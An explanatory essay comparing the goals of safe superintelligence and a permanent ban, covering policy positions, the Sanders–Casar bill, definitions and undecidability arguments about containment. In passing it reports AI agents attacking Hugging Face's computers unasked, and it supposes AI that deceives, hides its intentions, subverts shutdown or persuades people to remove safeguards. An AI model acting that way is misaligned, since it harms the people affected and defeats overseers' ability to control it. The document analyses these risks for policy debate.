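# Safe superintelligence or a permanent ban: which goal AI safety should pursue, and how the choice changes strategy

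## The two goals and the positions between them

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that clearly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, including scientific research, programming, persuasion and the design of further AI systems. Superhuman skill in a single field is not enough, since chess programs have had that since the 1990s. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, but several companies are trying to, and many people who expect them to succeed fear that the result could be a catastrophe. These people roughly agree on the danger but disagree about the ultimate goal. Some want safe superintelligence, meaning that somebody should build it once it is known how to do so safely. Others want a permanent ban. Many want something in between, and it is often hard to tell from their current demands which of the two goals they have in mind.

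Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, or goals that are good for people, even when the system is more capable than they are. The system's greater capability makes this difficult, because makers can switch off or retrain a weaker system that misbehaves, but a stronger one might anticipate the correction and prevent it. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects, a usage that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2002. An AI takeover that left everyone alive but with no further say in what happens would count.

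Neither "safe" nor "superintelligence" has a settled definition. OpenAI holds that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. People who speak of safe superintelligence may therefore mean either that it is aligned or that humans reliably control it. The progressive news site Common Dreams uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually all domains, while TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* describes it as AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions, or that could threaten humanity. A ban based on TechRadar's definition would apply at an earlier stage of AI development, perhaps a much earlier one.

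### Five positions

Most of what people in this debate ask for falls under one of five headings. In order of how much they would hold development back:

1. Build first, as safely as possible. Someone is going to build superintelligence, so the most careful developers should get there before the others.
2. Build at a slowed, coordinated pace. Companies and governments agree to go slower than they could, and use the time for safety.
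3. A moratorium. Everybody stops for a fixed or limited period.
4. A conditional prohibition. Nobody may build superintelligence until stated conditions hold, such as a scientific consensus that it would be safe.
5. A permanent ban. Nobody may build it, and the prohibition contains no condition under which it ends.

The case for building superintelligence first rests on the premise that a less careful rival will build it anyway, so abstaining changes only who wins. Acting on that premise means racing, or developing AI faster than one thinks safe because a rival might get there first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) denies that this describes Anthropic, the company he heads. He describes a Race to the Top, in which a company shows that careful practice is possible and lets recruits and customers push other companies to copy it. Yet he also writes that authoritarian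 states must not build AI first, and he concedes that his method works best for the company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. These views include a good part of the premise for racing, whether or not the label fits. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, attacked the premise itself in November 2026. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he called it "lazy" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to develop it safely. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician whose reaction Common Dreams collected, noted that Wang did not say Meta would slow down.

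Advocates of a slower, coordinated pace still intend to reach superintelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which preceded the essay above, Amodei (2026) proposes three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common standards and limits among companies in democracies, and as much coordination with authoritarian governments as is possible given how hard they are to check on. He says pacing does not mean halting model training, and he thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The sequel adds a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their own more capable successors. Under that limit, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model for this purpose, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts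 and Lawmakers Warn*.

Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, wants far more time. His Plan A, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, would replace the race with roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a joint regulatory regime with China as the central part of the plan. The timeline is a decade rather than a year or two, but the goal is still to reach superintelligence after researchers have had time to solve alignment.

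A moratorium stops development without settling the final goal, so people who want safe superintelligence and people who fear any superintelligence can both support a one-year pause. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, told Common Dreams readers that he strongly supports a temporary, global pause on frontier research (work on the most capable models). Fithian proposes stopping the training of new frontier models immediately, negotiating with China to make the halt international, and letting society deliberate about what to do next. A common objection is that researchers might not be able to use the time well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current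 models and wants more time to study them, but he still opposes a pause. Another weakness is that a pause with a fixed end date would expire even if researchers had learned nothing.

A conditional prohibition ends when a test is met, whereas the moratorium ends on a set date. The test specifies what must be true before the prohibition ends and who must certify it. Some company statements come close to this position. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and NDTV Profit reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI adds that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. Nearly all of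 these positions therefore include a condition, but they differ on who judges whether it is met and what happens in the meantime. Under the companies' schemes, development continues up to the next threshold. A conditional prohibition keeps superintelligence off limits until the condition is certified as met, and the burden of proof lies with those who want to build it.

Under a permanent ban, there is no safety test that would allow superintelligence to be built. People can support such a ban for two reasons, which need different arguments. Some believe that nobody could ever make a superintelligence safe, or certify that it was safe. Others believe that superintelligence would be bad to have even if it were safe. Evidence of progress in alignment should weaken the first reason but not the second.

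### Two camps or two plans

People arguing in public rarely distinguish five positions. In October 2025, Max Tegmark described only two in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a post on the forum LessWrong (Tegmark, 2025). Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. His Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members typically believe that superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, China, missing regulation or "Moloch" (competition that drives everybody to a result nobody wants), and conclude that their own company or country had better build it first. Camp B opposes a race because its members believe it would end in loss of control, tyranny, disempowerment or extinction.

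Tegmark's evidence for the split came from two public statements. In 2023, members of both camps, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a warning about extinction from AI. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support. Tegmark offered it to the chief executive of every frontier AI company in the United States, and none signed. This is suggestive, but people can decline to sign without wanting a race. Tegmark reports that someone at a leading company would have signed but feared the professional consequences. A commenter who evidently works at OpenAI refused because "superintelligence" has no agreed definition and because they thought a prohibition would probably drive development into secrecy, which they considered terrible for safety.

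Tegmark also observed that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines, which companies may not sell until independent experts have approved them. But support for binding law no longer shows which goal a person holds. By November 2026 Amodei, whom Tegmark's test would place in Camp A, was proposing legislation with mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and a speed limit, though he still wanted superhuman AI built and opposed a pause.

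The most relevant objection came from a commenter whom a reply identifies as Raemon. The commenter thought Tegmark's post would deepen the polarisation he complained of, and said that any serious attempt at nuance has to distinguish "never build ASI" from "don't build ASI until it can be done safely". Tegmark's two sides don't separate these positions. His description of Camp B fits only the second, since it looks forward to powerful but controllable AI tools and rules out full superintelligence only "until it can be devised to meet the agreed-upon safety standards". He added that whether anyone can do that remains controversial. Someone who would refuse superintelligence even after it met the standards also opposes the race, but has no obvious place in the description.

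Another commenter replied that the main question is whether racing is desirable under present conditions. Both groups answer no, and the commenter claimed that they recommend the same things for now, so they can be called B1 and B2 and left in Camp B. This seems a fair defence of Tegmark's purpose, since he wanted to break the habit of sorting everybody into friends and enemies of AI, and a single question is enough for that. But it doesn't capture what people want, because B1 sees a successful prohibition as the goal itself, while B2 sees it as a way to buy time. As a later commenter pointed out, the two groups would have nothing left to disagree about if safe alignment turned out to be impossible or humanity decided against superintelligence for good. Until then, the disagreement remains. Two activist groups, PauseAI and Stop AI, are cited in the same thread as organised examples of this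 contrast, though with the insistence that they are currently on the same team.

Camp A has the same fault, though the commenters emphasized it less. It groups people who would build as fast as their rivals force them to with people who, like Kokotajlo, would spend a decade under a treaty before building anything superhuman. Others fit neither camp. One commenter on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* complained that Tegmark did not seem to understand the position of people who want an all-out attempt at global coordination, and safety work in case that fails, but don't want a relatively responsible developer to halt unilaterally.

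*Plan 1 and Plan 2* (2025), a reply posted on LessWrong soon afterwards, rejects the language of sides. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and then put humanity on a better path, so that it can build aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make the transition to superintelligence go well even if the race continues. The reply argues that people choose between the plans mostly because they disagree about facts. Those who think that superintelligence built under race conditions would likely end in catastrophe are more likely to work on Plan 1. Those who think that a little safety effort would likely make it go well, or that this is at least easier than getting a strong international slowdown, are more likely to work on Plan 2. A person can work on one plan and support the other. The author estimates that Plan 2 gets much more money, so even someone with more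 hope for Plan 2 may find that an extra dollar does more good in Plan 1. The reply also warns that asking people which side they are on would push sincere safety researchers closer to those who merely rationalise their wish to build superintelligence first.

Commenters doubted that the two plans are that compatible. One argued that having many experts work on Plan 2 suggests to the public that the risks are manageable, and lets those who want to race argue that these experts would be calling for a halt if the danger were really so great. Another saw a direct trade-off, because someone who has given up on stopping the race has some reason to want the safety-minded competitors to move faster.

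For the choice of a final goal, though, it matters more that Plan 1 already assumes one. It stops the race so that people can build aligned superintelligence later. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* acknowledges only in a footnote that the plan is underspecified and that a ban could come with or without an exit plan. Tegmark's camps at least leave room for people who never want superintelligence, while *Plan 1 and Plan 2* treats their view as a variant of the view that it should be built later.

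### From relinquishment to prohibition

The idea of not building is older than most of the technical work on building safely. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could produce self-replicating dangers that no one could control. He thought the only realistic answer was relinquishment, which meant deliberately not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. The people who went on to found the study of AI risk mostly worked on how to build AI safely instead. In the same year Eliezer Yudkowsky helped set up the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2001 he published a long treatment of how one might create a "friendly" AI. He expected superintelligence to come and thought it would be enormously desirable if it were friendly. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014)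 brought the control problem to a wide readership, and it also treated the problem as one to solve before superintelligence arrived. Amodei, who dates his involvement in safety research to 2016, says he concluded then that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so the question was never just whether to build it.

The call to stop returned in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company did so. Later calls were for longer halts. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argued for closing "the gates" to both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI across most tasks, and for building something else instead. In September 2025 Yudkowsky, who had started out hoping to build a friendly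 superintelligence, and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide halt. The Statement on Superintelligence followed in October. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought the demand to Congress with a bill to ban superintelligence, which Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described as sweeping.

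By late 2026 people with power have to take a position on these goals. Amodei says he changed his mind about the speed of AI development partly because AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, now that AI systems help to build their successors, and partly because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. On 30 November he and OpenAI each published proposals for limits. Common Dreams reports that Casar answered Amodei the same night, saying that slowing down is not enough and that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Sanders intends to bring the bill back in January, according to TechRadar, which contrasts its permanent prohibition with OpenAI's plan to raise the limits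 as safety techniques improve. The new Congress will have Democratic majorities in both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice of candidate, but they find it unclear how lawmakers will interpret that mandate.

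## What makes a ban permanent

Sanders and Casar call their ban on superintelligence permanent, but the same bill contains a pause that is supposed to end, and most other demands for a prohibition include a condition for lifting it. These texts can be compared by what they forbid, when the prohibition ends, and who decides that. "Permanent" describes only the second, but how long a prohibition lasts in practice depends on all three. People will press for the repeal of a ban that outlaws software they use every day, and a conditional ban may never end if nobody has the authority to certify that its condition has been met.

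The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The full text, given in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, says the prohibition should be "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". Stop AI, a peaceful civil disobedience group, asks governments to ban AGI permanently because it thinks no experiment could ever show that such a system will stay safe forever. PauseAI asks for a global pause in training the most powerful general systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI,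 proposes measures meant to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), and Sanders and Casar introduced it on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the act's two prohibitions. They end in different ways, so they need separate rows in the table.

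| Text | What it forbids | When it ends | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence (Future of Life Institute) | Developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Not before broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | Scientists and the public, with no certifying body |
| Stop AI's proposal | General-purpose AI as capable as GPT-4 or more so | Never | Governments, with an agency whose members must believe that controlling superhuman AI is impossible |
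| PauseAI's demand | Training the most powerful general AI systems | When people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control | An international agency |
| *A Narrow Path* | Developing AI that humans do not control, above all superintelligence | The first phase should hold for 20 years | National governments at first, then international institutions as well |
| The bill's ban (Stan) | Developing or deploying AI that exceeds humans in most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity | Never | Congress, by repealing it |
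| The bill's pause (Stan) | Work on AI trained with 10^25 or more operations | When a new Department of AI is fully staffed and has set clear rules | The department, and whoever staffs it |

Proposed bans are usually conditional. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, under which the halt lasts until AI development can proceed without the listed risks.

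### What counts as superintelligence

Stop AI's proposal has by far the widest scope. The group says it wants to ban smarter-than-human AI, but its definition includes every model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and few people would call smarter than humans. Stop AI wants governments to start by destroying any neural network trained with more than 10^25 operations, about what it says GPT-4 needed. It then wants to lower this cap to 10^12 as a precaution, because better algorithms will let developers do more with less computing.

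The lower figure seems to rest on a mistake. Stop AI compares it to IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but Watson's rating of 80 teraFLOPs was a speed, in operations per second, whereas the cap counts all the operations in a training run. A modern graphics card performs 10^12 operations in a fraction of a second. The cap would therefore outlaw almost every neural network in use, including small ones that read handwriting or medical scans, and leave very little room for the specialised tools Stop AI hopes to allow. The group accepts that a swift phase-out might make infrastructure collapse, but considers this better than extinction. Aguirre's proposal to block AGI as well as superintelligence is less restrictive.

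The wording of the Sanders–Casar bill changed before its introduction, in ways that affect which AI systems would be legal. An early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any AI system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any that somebody could easily modify to do so. The press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government, and a system has to meet only one of the two tests to be covered.

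On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, Astra matches people across a broad range of tasks, so the early wording would have outlawed it at once, and a federal agency would have supervised its destruction. Even if he exaggerated, "a broad range" is a low bar for a model that can program, translate and answer exam questions.

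Under the 23 September wording, the answer depends on which humans are used for comparison. A prosecutor could argue that Astra already does better than the average adult in most domains of written work. OpenAI could reply that the proper comparison is with the best specialist in each domain, and that Astra does not beat all of them. Neither the press release nor Stan's account of the bill specifies which comparison applies. The Statement is clearer because it specifies "all humans", though people can still argue over "significantly" and "essentially". I suspect the choice of comparison matters more than the change from "match" to "exceed", since it could move the date the ban begins to apply by years.

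A system that proves theorems no human can prove, but does nothing else, seems to fall outside both versions of the first clause, because mathematics is one domain. The early summary's phrase about easy modification, which the press release lacks, complicates this. If engineers built the system by training a general model on mathematics, a little more training might make it good at law or biology, and the early summary would then cover it. Stan also gives the bill's wording as "most domains or tasks", and many tasks in physics, engineering and finance are largely mathematics. A system could perhaps exceed people at most tasks on some list without being good at most domains, so whether the bill covers it would depend on who wrote the list.

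The strangest case is an uploaded human mind, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain that thinks as that person does. Nobody can make one yet. A court would first have to decide whether an upload counts as an artificial intelligence. If it does, the early summary would forbid it, because a faithful upload matches human performance almost by definition. The later wording would allow it as long as it was no more able than the original person. But its operators could run it a thousand times faster, or run many copies together, and it might soon outperform any human in most domains without becoming wiser. The provision for destroying illegal systems also raises a problem, because on some views of personal identity, destroying an upload would kill a person. Such cases matter more for a permanent law than for a one-year pause, because the permanent law would still be in force when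 they arose.

The second clause fits the bill's purpose better than the first because it concerns what a system could do to people rather than how clever it is. It would keep a harmless mathematics system legal but might ban a narrow system that could design a catastrophic pathogen. The clause is hard to apply, however, because nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity by letting it try. The answer also depends on how many copies there are, what access they have to computers and money, and how good everyone else's defences are.

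Casar also pointed to a third category. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. If the capacity to deceive is enough, this ban could be wider than the one on superintelligence, because any chatbot that can write fiction can also write a convincing lie. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for, which would be much milder than a ban. The sponsors' documents differ similarly about systems that can subvert shutdown commands. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office put them under the ban, but the later press release lists this ability among those that would be removed under the department's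 supervision.

An earlier Senate bill uses a different definition. As Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarises it, that bill sets up a programme to assess AI that works on its own for long stretches, does at least as well as people in most cognitive domains, and might modify itself to escape human control. Requiring all three features narrows the category, leaving out a brilliant system that acts only when somebody asks it a question. According to Congress.wiki, the programme would develop options for "preventing or managing" superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation, if it seemed likely to arise, but the bill does not ban it. A vague definition does little harm there, because at worst a mistake would lead to an unnecessary assessment. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a mistake could mean up to 20 years in prison, and American courts can strike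 down criminal laws that ordinary people cannot understand.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, objects to the Statement because he thinks nobody can define "superintelligence" in a way that tells a developer or an inspector whether a given system qualifies. Tegmark replies that legislators first decide they want to prevent something, and the people who draft laws and regulations then work out a definition that is good enough to enforce. On this view, the Statement needs no more precision than it has, because it declares what its signatories want.

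The bill gives each of them some support. Once two legislators wanted a ban, a definition did follow, and they revised it before introducing the bill. But the revised definition still doesn't specify which humans count. For the pause, which has to work from the first day, the drafters used a compute threshold instead. This is much more practical than a definition by capability, because a company can work out the size of a training run before it starts and an inspector can check it, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. Stan reports that the section-by-section summary gives the threshold as 10^25 operations, the same as Stop AI's opening cap, so the pause would cover new models of roughly GPT-4's size and above.

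The compute threshold is only a proxy for danger, however, and it becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who argued against a long pause in 2023, estimated from the human brain's computing power that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold. An uploaded mind might need no training run at all. A regulator could keep lowering the limit, but would then outlaw more and more harmless systems along with the dangerous ones. This matters much more for a permanent law than for a pause of a few months. So Tegmark's answer seems to me adequate for a moratorium, and for a conditional prohibition whose administrators can revise the definition. Barak's objection is stronger against a permanent ban written into statute, because legislators would have to define a technology nobody has seen,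 and the definition would have to work for decades.

### Conditions that may never be met

People who agree on the Statement's wording disagree about what kind of demand it is. The Future of Life Institute describes it as a prohibition, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes it as a moratorium. Stuart Russell, a signatory and the co-author of a standard textbook on AI, calls it a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", as quoted in The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

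This argument has some merit, since nobody describes the approval rules for new medicines as a ban on medicines. By the same reasoning, the Statement would not stop a developer who could show that a superintelligence was safe. But drug companies know what trials to run and which agency will read the results, and many drugs have passed. Nobody has an accepted test for the safety of a superintelligence, so Russell's requirement would immediately stop every attempt to build one. It would differ from a permanent ban mainly in allowing development later, if someone could meet the requirement.

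His description also leaves out half of the Statement, the requirement for strong public buy-in, which is separate from safety. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, but most people still didn't want it because they feared for their livelihoods or simply disliked the idea, the prohibition would remain. The phrase "not lifted before" also makes the Statement stricter than a licensing rule, because it makes both conditions necessary for ending the prohibition without obliging anyone to end it once they are met. People who never want superintelligence and people who hope to build it in ten years can therefore both consistently sign the Statement.

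Such a prohibition could be permanent in effect, because its scientific condition is demanding. The consensus must be that superintelligence "will be done" safely and controllably, which is a prediction about the people who build it as well as a finding about what is technically possible. A researcher might think alignment is solved in principle and still expect a careless company to skip the difficult steps. Some scientists may also accept Stop AI's argument that no experiment can show that a system will stay safe forever, and then no evidence would persuade them to join the consensus. Whether their dissent would block a consensus depends on how "broad" it must be. The Statement doesn't specify what percentage of scientists must agree or who would count them, which is normal for a one-sentence petition but would be a serious gap in a law.

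Barnett thinks that a halt might well become indefinite even if its advocates sincerely want it to be short. By an indefinite pause he means legal restrictions that keep advanced AI from spreading for more than ten years longer than it otherwise would, and that have no fixed, predictable expiry date. In 2023 he put the chance of this at between 10% and 50%. He describes three ways it could happen, and takes two of his examples from nuclear power:

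1. Governments write an indefinite halt into law from the start, as many countries have done with human cloning.
2. Governments impose a temporary halt and then extend it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a moratorium on nuclear energy that was to last three months. It became part of a plan to close all of the country's nuclear plants.
3. Regulators impose rules so strict that they amount to a ban. It remains legal to build nuclear plants in the United States, but capacity has hardly grown since 1990, which Barnett attributes partly to agencies' freedom to keep tightening the requirements.

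He gives several reasons to expect the same for AI. If the law requires proof that a system is safe, developers may be unable to provide it for decades or longer, because the danger people worry about most is an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination. Workers who fear for their jobs, and people who prefer things as they are, would want to keep the halt whatever safety researchers found. Lifting the halt could also become more dangerous the longer it lasted, because chips would keep improving and developers could train far more powerful systems almost as soon as it ended. Barnett calls this a compute overhang, and he expects governments that foresee it to delay lifting the halt.

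The nuclear examples are weaker evidence than they first appear. Germany passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, then extended the reactors' operating lives in 2010. The 2011 moratorium suspended that extension, so it revived an old policy with strong public support rather than turning an accepted technology into a forbidden one by inertia. In the United States, high construction costs and cheap natural gas also discouraged new plants, and it is hard to tell how much of the construction cost was due to regulation. Still, the American case is probably the best analogy for a safety requirement like Russell's, because nobody there had to vote for a ban.

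Barnett also mentions halts that ended quickly. Biologists stopped certain experiments on recombinant DNA (genetic material joined together from different organisms) in 1974 and met the next year to agree on precautions for resuming them. The US government stopped funding some research on making viruses more dangerous in 2014 and resumed it in 2017, after adopting a procedure for reviewing proposals. In both cases the researchers wanted to continue, and somebody had the job of writing rules that would let them. The bans on human cloning have mostly lacked any such process. Barnett's remaining example is the nuclear powers' halt to testing in 1958, which he treats as a temporary halt that later became a treaty, but it supports the opposite point. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the United States followed, and the treaty came only in 1963. Temporary halts can become permanent, but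 they can also fail before anyone has met the conditions for ending them.

If this is the right lesson, a conditional prohibition is most likely to become permanent when nobody has the task of ending it. The Statement gives no body that task, but the bill does, and the bill's condition for ending its pause is far easier to meet than scientific consensus. The pause ends once the Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has clear rules, after which companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The department has to be ready to judge whether advanced AI is safe, but nobody has to show that it is safe before the pause ends. A president who wanted AI to go ahead could fill the posts fast and issue lax rules. A president who wanted to stop it, or a Senate that refused to confirm the nominees, could keep the pause in place for as long as they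 liked, even for years, by leaving the department short of staff.

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* estimates that its first set of measures would work for 20 years if executed correctly. The figure is not an expiry date. If rivals found ways around the measures sooner, the protection would end early. If the measures still worked after 20 years, governments would presumably have to decide whether to keep them. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a guide to campaigning for such policies, aims to prevent superintelligence and keep humanity in control, and it sets no time limit on that aim.

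### Permanent until repeal

Even if Congress passes a permanent ban on superintelligence, a later Congress can repeal it like any other statute. Repeal would require a majority in both chambers and the president's approval, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. A constitutional amendment would be harder to undo, but it could also be repealed, as the Prohibition amendment was in 1933.

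Whether a ban is permanent affects who has to act to keep or lift it. A moratorium with an end date expires unless its supporters renew it. Under a conditional prohibition, people who want to build superintelligence have to convince whoever certifies the condition, which may be a small group of experts or officials. Under a permanent ban, they have to win a political majority, and they can lose even if the experts agree with them. This protects the ban against a captured or impatient regulator. It also means that good evidence of safety could go unused for a long time, a drawback only for people who would want superintelligence if it were safe.

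Stop AI tries to secure permanence in another way, by restricting who can join the federal agency it proposes. Only people who believe that controlling superhuman AI is impossible would be admitted, out of concern that anyone else would fail to keep up the ban. Such an agency would be unlikely to recommend ending the ban however much alignment research improved. Under a conditional ban, the choice of certifiers may thus matter as much as the condition they apply. Certifiers selected for the same belief could quietly make the ban permanent, while certifiers eager to build superhuman AI could declare a demanding condition met after a few months.

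Because Congress can repeal a permanent ban, people who don't share its final goal can support it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, saying a ban would be positive "for the foreseeable future". That is a weaker commitment than the bill's own. Someone who wants safe superintelligence in the end might reason that a permanent statute is simpler to write than a conditional one, gives companies no threshold to argue about, and can be repealed when it is no longer needed. But by then the ban might have its own defenders, including many who never cared about that person's condition for lifting it.

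## Whether superintelligence can be made safe

A condition for lifting a ban matters only if somebody could one day meet it. People who doubt that anyone will often point out that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. That is true, but it fits three very different beliefs:

- No method could ever make a superintelligence safe. Waiting then achieves nothing, and a prohibition ought to be permanent.
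- Some method could, but it lies far beyond what researchers can do today. This supports a conditional prohibition.
- Work now under way will probably produce a good enough method in time. This supports building, at whatever pace the work allows.

None of these beliefs alone determines which goal to pursue. Someone who thinks perfect safety is impossible might still accept a small risk for a large gain, and someone who expects alignment to succeed might still not want superintelligence. Anyone unsure whether safety is impossible or only distant can support a conditional prohibition, since it would stay in place if its condition could never be met.

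### From undecidable to uncontainable

The best-known attempt to prove that safety is impossible is *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), which builds on a result by Alan Turing. In the 1930s, Turing showed that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every computer program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. A problem like this, which no procedure can solve in every case, is called undecidable. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* argues that predicting harm from a superintelligence is undecidable too.

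They describe a superintelligent machine as a program that takes in the state of the world and acts on what it computes. To contain it, a controller would have to block the program whenever it would harm people and let it run otherwise, so the controller needs a harm checker that is always right. The proof that no such checker exists has four steps:

1. Take any program T and build a new program that first runs T in isolation and then runs a routine that harms people.
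2. The new program reaches the harmful routine only if T stops, so it does harm exactly when T stops.
3. A perfect harm checker, applied to the new program, would therefore reveal whether T stops.
4. Since T could be any program, the checker would solve Turing's problem, which nothing can do.

The proof is valid, but it shows only that every checker fails on some program. The claim in the paper's title would require every checker to fail on the particular superintelligence somebody builds. Some programs can be checked. For example, anyone can verify that a program that adds two numbers and then stops is harmless. Developers choose which program to run, and Turing's result doesn't prevent them from choosing one they have managed to check.

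Alfonseca and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any other program, and that its instructions must include at least one that harms humans. Predicting what this one machine will do, across all the inputs it might receive, is then as hard as predicting what all programs will do. This is a better argument than the simple version, because a question about a single machine can be undecidable if its inputs vary without limit. But it also assumes that the machine will carry out the harmful instruction when some computation leads to it. A laptop can simulate a missile launch without launching anything, since computing something is different from acting on it. Designers could let a machine reason freely and put a much simpler component, which they can verify, between its reasoning and the world. A superintelligence might well talk people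 into removing that component, which is a serious worry but not a question of computability.

Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment so that it allows no mistakes in either direction. A more cautious checker would block every program it can't prove harmless, so its only errors would be blocking some harmless programs. Engineers already verify some safety-critical software by restricting what programs may do, and Alfonseca and colleagues mention train scheduling as an example. They reject this approach for superintelligence because a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change would need a general programming language and the whole world as its input. They may be right, but this is an unproven judgement about how useful a restricted machine could be. They also concede that people run billions of unverified programs every day with good practical confidence, and say only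 that it isn't obvious whether the same confidence could extend to superintelligence.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes even the general result. Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's finding to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Fox finds that the theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being contained or moral, and thinks we may well be able to prove that humans can switch off certain systems. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but point out that developers could build aligned AIs from a finite set of operations already proven aligned. They conclude that safety should come from the architecture rather than from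 tests on a finished model. This approach doesn't help with today's leading systems, which are trained neural networks, but it does contradict the claim that safety is impossible in principle.

A newer version of the impossibility argument concerns machines that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, grants that one fixed, finite system can in principle be verified at one moment. But he proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a system now certified as safe will still be safe after its next change to itself. He argues that a second AI supervising the first wouldn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI and would need its own supervisor. By his argument, only narrow AI could remain certified as safe.

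Here again, being unable to verify safety in every case doesn't rule out verifying it in some. Developers could let an AI make only those changes to itself that are proven safe. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, which seems fair, but no theorem establishes how much generality a superintelligence needs. An AI could outperform every human scientist even if it were allowed to rewrite itself only in limited ways.

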